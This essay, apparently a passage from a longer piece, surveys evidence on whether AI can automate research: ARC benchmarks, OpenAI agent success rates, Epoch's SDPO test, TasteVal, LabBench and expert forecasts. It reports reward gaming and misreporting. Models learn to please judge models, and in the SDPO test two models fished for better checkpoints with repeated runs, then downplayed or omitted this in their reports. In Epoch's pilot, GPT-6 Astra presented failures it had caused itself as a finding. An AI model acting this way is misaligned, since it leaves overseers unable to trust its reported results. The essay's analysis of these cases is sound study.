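A thousand experts could review the reports in a month, at great expense, but running the experiments at a thousand laboratory benches would still take six years. Developers can train another model to judge the work instead, but DeepSeek found that models learn to score well with such judges without doing better work. Training with a judge model also can't teach a model to distinguish good research plans from merely plausible ones if the judge can't distinguish them itself.

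Progress so far has been fastest where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI trends, found that improvement had sped up on three metrics, mostly covering programming and mathematics. AI companies had aimed their training at both areas, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Abilities learned on tasks that are easy to check could still carry over to tasks that are hard to check. A model that has learned to look for gaps in proofs may also look for them in a contract, and most jobs that are hard to judge contain parts that are easy to judge. To find out how much carries over, it helps to distinguish unfamiliar tasks, which can still have exact answers, from tasks with no agreed answer, which can be as familiar as writing a business plan.

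### Unfamiliar puzzles with exact answers

The ARC tests were made for the first obstacle. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, introduced them in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce skill at almost anything. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns skills that neither it nor its developers prepared for. Each of the original puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The puzzles draw only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each has its own rule, so remembering old solutions helps little.

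In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle. Software ran every program on the example grids, kept those that reproduced all the examples, and chose the answer by a vote among their outputs. This solved about half of a public set of puzzles, compared with roughly 9 percent when GPT-4o answered directly. The examples were an imperfect check on the programs. For instance, if every example grid looks the same when flipped top to bottom, a program that mirrors grids left to right and one that rotates them by 180 degrees will both pass, but they may give different answers on the new grid.

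Reasoning models then did much of this work in their chains of thought. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on a hidden set of puzzles, and 87.5 percent when it used about 170 times as much computing. A harder version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, seemed to restore the gap between people and machines. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that the released version of o3, which used far less computing than the preview, scored 3 percent on it. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 percent.

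ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small games that have no instructions. The player must find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. People could solve every game, while the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, the ARC Prize organisation, which runs the tests, verified scores for GPT-6.2 Astra of 70.3 percent on the standard set-up and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The model was the same in both, so the extra 30 points came from the software around it, which people had designed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard set-up.

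These results are hard to reconcile with the view that such systems only complete patterns from their training text. They are weaker evidence about how efficiently the systems learn, which was Chollet's main interest. A hidden test set stops a model from memorising answers, but once a test is famous, developers can produce any number of similar puzzles and train models on them. Someone playing an ARC game for the first time has had no such practice. Players always find out in the end whether they have won, so a perfect score does not show that a system has overcome the second obstacle.

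### How much research can agents do?

Some AI research can be judged by a measurement, such as a model's loss, while other parts depend on judging which question is worth a month's work. AI research is also especially important economically, because AI that improved it could speed up all later progress.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished tasks from its own researchers without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

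| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

Success also varied by type of work. It was 79 percent for watching training runs for problems and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Whether a success rate of 46 percent is useful depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task and does it personally whenever the agent fails. If checking takes 5 minutes, the expected time is 5 minutes plus 54 percent of three hours, or about 1 hour 42 minutes. If checking takes 90 minutes, the expected time is about 3 hours 7 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. Delegating saves time only if checking takes less than the success rate multiplied by the length of the task, which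 here is about 83 minutes.

OpenAI's data has the great strength of coming from real tasks. But OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the figures can't separate improvements in the agents from better choices about what to give them. Finishing a task also doesn't mean it was worth doing. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews in which researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

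*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether agents can make a discovery of their own. Epoch AI picked a recent training method by human researchers, SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 GPU-hours, but no internet access.

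Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gain. Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of it, but the method made training slower. At equal training times, the part of the method that counted achieved 15 percent, and that part seems to have copied methods Sol already had. Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, according to Owen's full report (2026).

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. If such runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average score about 1.5 points above the mean, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 wrote in its working that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. So even a numerical score is a poor check unless somebody also controls how the agent obtains it.

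Newer models that probably knew SDPO from their training data still failed to match it, which suggests that carrying out the idea was difficult too. But this is a single discovery, and matching it is a hard standard because Epoch chose a method that had worked. Many capable researchers with the same budget would presumably also have failed to find anything as good.

### Choosing experiments and choosing projects

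*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tried to measure judgement separately from programming skill. The model under test describes an experiment in words instead of writing code. Another agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment on one graphics chip and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. Each of the eight tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model, had a budget of 40 hours on the chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

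If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

When judged by final score, however, regardless of how long they took, the models improved at a steady rate, doubling every 14.6 months. The two findings are compatible if progress on a task slows towards the end, because a modest difference in quality can then produce a large reduction in computing. Suppose the expert reaches 95 percent of the final score after 20 hours and spends another 20 on the last 5 percent. A model whose results are only about 5 percent better at every point reaches the expert's final score in half the time, and so has a multiplier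 of 2.

TasteVal can show that a model surpasses people, because it scores experiments by what they achieved rather than by whether an expert would have approved of them. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick, clear feedback. They also set the problems themselves, so their result covers only how to pursue a goal that someone else has chosen.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests the choice of goals. Experienced AI safety researchers compared written research proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which they had strong preferences. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher.

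With 92 pairs, the margin of error on 60 percent is about ten points either way, so the model may have done little better than chance. Nobody carried out the proposals, so TASTE measures whether a model agrees with the experts and can't show whether the experts are right. A model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks where it disagreed with them.

### When results come slowly

Research in biology also requires judgement, and its results are slow to arrive. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests agents on 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories in drug discovery and genomics. Agents received everything the laboratory knew at the time and had to choose the next step. The researchers marked each choice against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory did. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of the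 criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next experiment. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

This result looks much worse than the one on TasteVal, perhaps partly because LabBench allows only one choice. In TasteVal, a model could recover from a bad experiment by seeing the result and trying another, which is faster on a graphics chip than at a laboratory bench. LabBench also treats the laboratory's decision as correct, so some of the "wrong" choices might have worked.

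There is a similar split between methods and questions in political science. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Models also struggle with ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave them some of its own regular tasks, including graphic design and research planning, and graded their work as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65 percent of the requirements and did worse on open-ended tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models. Stronger models followed within weeks, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2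 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in the new round met the standard for employees.

Meeting 65 percent of the requirements doesn't save 65 percent of the labour, because somebody has to find and fix the faults. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason why AI's economic effect lags behind its test scores. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, and the share had stopped growing. Profit is a lagging and rather crude indicator, since competition can pass the gains on to customers. Still, an industrial revolution would need a far larger effect. Economic gains could also come in jumps, each time AI becomes good enough at a task that nobody needs to repair its output. Epoch has already seen AI reach that point with basic charts, which it dropped from the test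 because Fable 5.1 usually got them right in one try.

### Three sceptics

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that language models start from the wrong place, because they learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen when it acts. In his view, predicting the next token isn't a real goal because the prediction doesn't change anything in the world, and without a goal, nothing determines which action was right.

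Reward training answers part of this. A model rewarded for a working program has a goal, and it learns from the consequences of what it wrote. But developers normally stop changing the weights before people use the model. After a year in a job, the model has its notes and stored files but has not learned as an employee would. To learn on the job, it would also have to cope with the slow, ambiguous feedback that makes such work hard to train for. People can cope with that feedback because they learn a lot from a few experiences.

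Ilya Sutskever expressed doubts about this in the November 2025 interview. He compared a current model to a student who becomes superb at competitive programming by practising for 10,000 hours, but will probably have a less distinguished career than a gifted student who practised for 100. He expected existing methods to keep improving without producing a system that learns as well as a person, and thought such a system was 5 to 20 years away. The 2026 proofs, which came after the interview, show that models can go well beyond the problems they practised on. But models practise a great deal in that field, so the 10,000-hour student could have found those proofs too. The low scores for choosing experiments and projects fit Sutskever's view better than the proofs do.

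Yann LeCun thinks text is the wrong training material. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes per second. The total is about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. Most of this visual data is repetitive, so the comparison exaggerates how much a child learns from it, although LeCun considers repetition useful because it gives a learner something to predict. LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to start a company based on these ideas, wants systems to learn world models. A world model predicts the outcome of an action in an abstract form, leaving out unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. The system then plans by comparing the predicted outcomes of different actions.

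The orbit experiments give LeCun some support, since a network learned to predict planetary motion almost perfectly without representing the forces involved. Success in ARC-AGI-3 counts against a strong version of his claim, because it is hard to win an unfamiliar game efficiently without working out what each action does. But these games are much smaller and more orderly than a physical setting such as a kitchen. If LeCun is right about the physical world, systems built on text could still transform mathematics, software and much office work, while robotics advances far less.

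### The case that scaling and rewards are enough

On Karnofsky's definition, AI could be transformative by greatly speeding up a few sciences, so optimists do not have to show that language models learn as people do. Many optimists expect AI research to be the first science to speed up. According to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, anyone who expects much of this research to be automated soon has to believe that it consists largely of work such as making software more efficient, designing and testing training experiments, and building interfaces, and that a great deal of this work is software engineering. They also have to believe that models are getting close to the ability of highly competent people, though the models need not be geniuses.

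The evidence for the last of these is strong in programming. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated researcher, but adds that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

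Some evidence also suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development. The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase, but it had no controlled experiment to confirm this, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

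The work that AI doesn't accelerate limits how large such a speed-up can be. If AI makes half of a research process ten times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole process runs 1.8 times as fast. Even infinite speed on that half would only double the pace. If AI makes 90 percent of the work ten times faster, the whole process runs 5.3 times as fast. So the sceptic's examples matter most if they describe a large share of the work and that share is hard to reduce. The optimist can reply that researchers can reduce it by replacing some slow experiments with simulations, and that better models may need fewer experiments. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of automated research cover only narrow, verifiable tasks, so good results on them don't show how large the remaining share is.

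Even without great ideas, cheap, round-the-clock engineering could change a lot. Much of the industrial revolution came from steady improvements to existing machines. But this argument relies on the quantity of engineering, and it would take far more reliable agents than the ones Epoch tested on its office work.

### Forecasts

Patel used to be closer to the sceptics. In a 2025 essay, Patel argued that models can't learn on the job, and compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. At the beginning of 2026, Patel would still have put superintelligence most of a decade away or further. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress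 in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who took part in a debate that Patel published on November 27, gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. These estimates are compatible, because someone can take a very fast outcome seriously and still think a slower one more likely.

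The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave later dates for a broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) said 2047. Because the milestone covers every such occupation, a single profession that depends on slow feedback or personal trust could delay it long after AI had transformed the rest of the economy. The panel also answered in April and May, before the largest mathematical results.

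Small pieces of evidence can change such dates substantially. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal trend into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from the middle of 2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive substitution, and it assumes that models are improving as quickly in real AI research as on eight tasks with fast feedback. In his new forecast, Patel similarly extrapolates from mathematics to every other field. Results in mathematics are easier to check reliably than those in any other science, so one would expect these systems to succeed there first, whether or not they will soon succeed in other fields.
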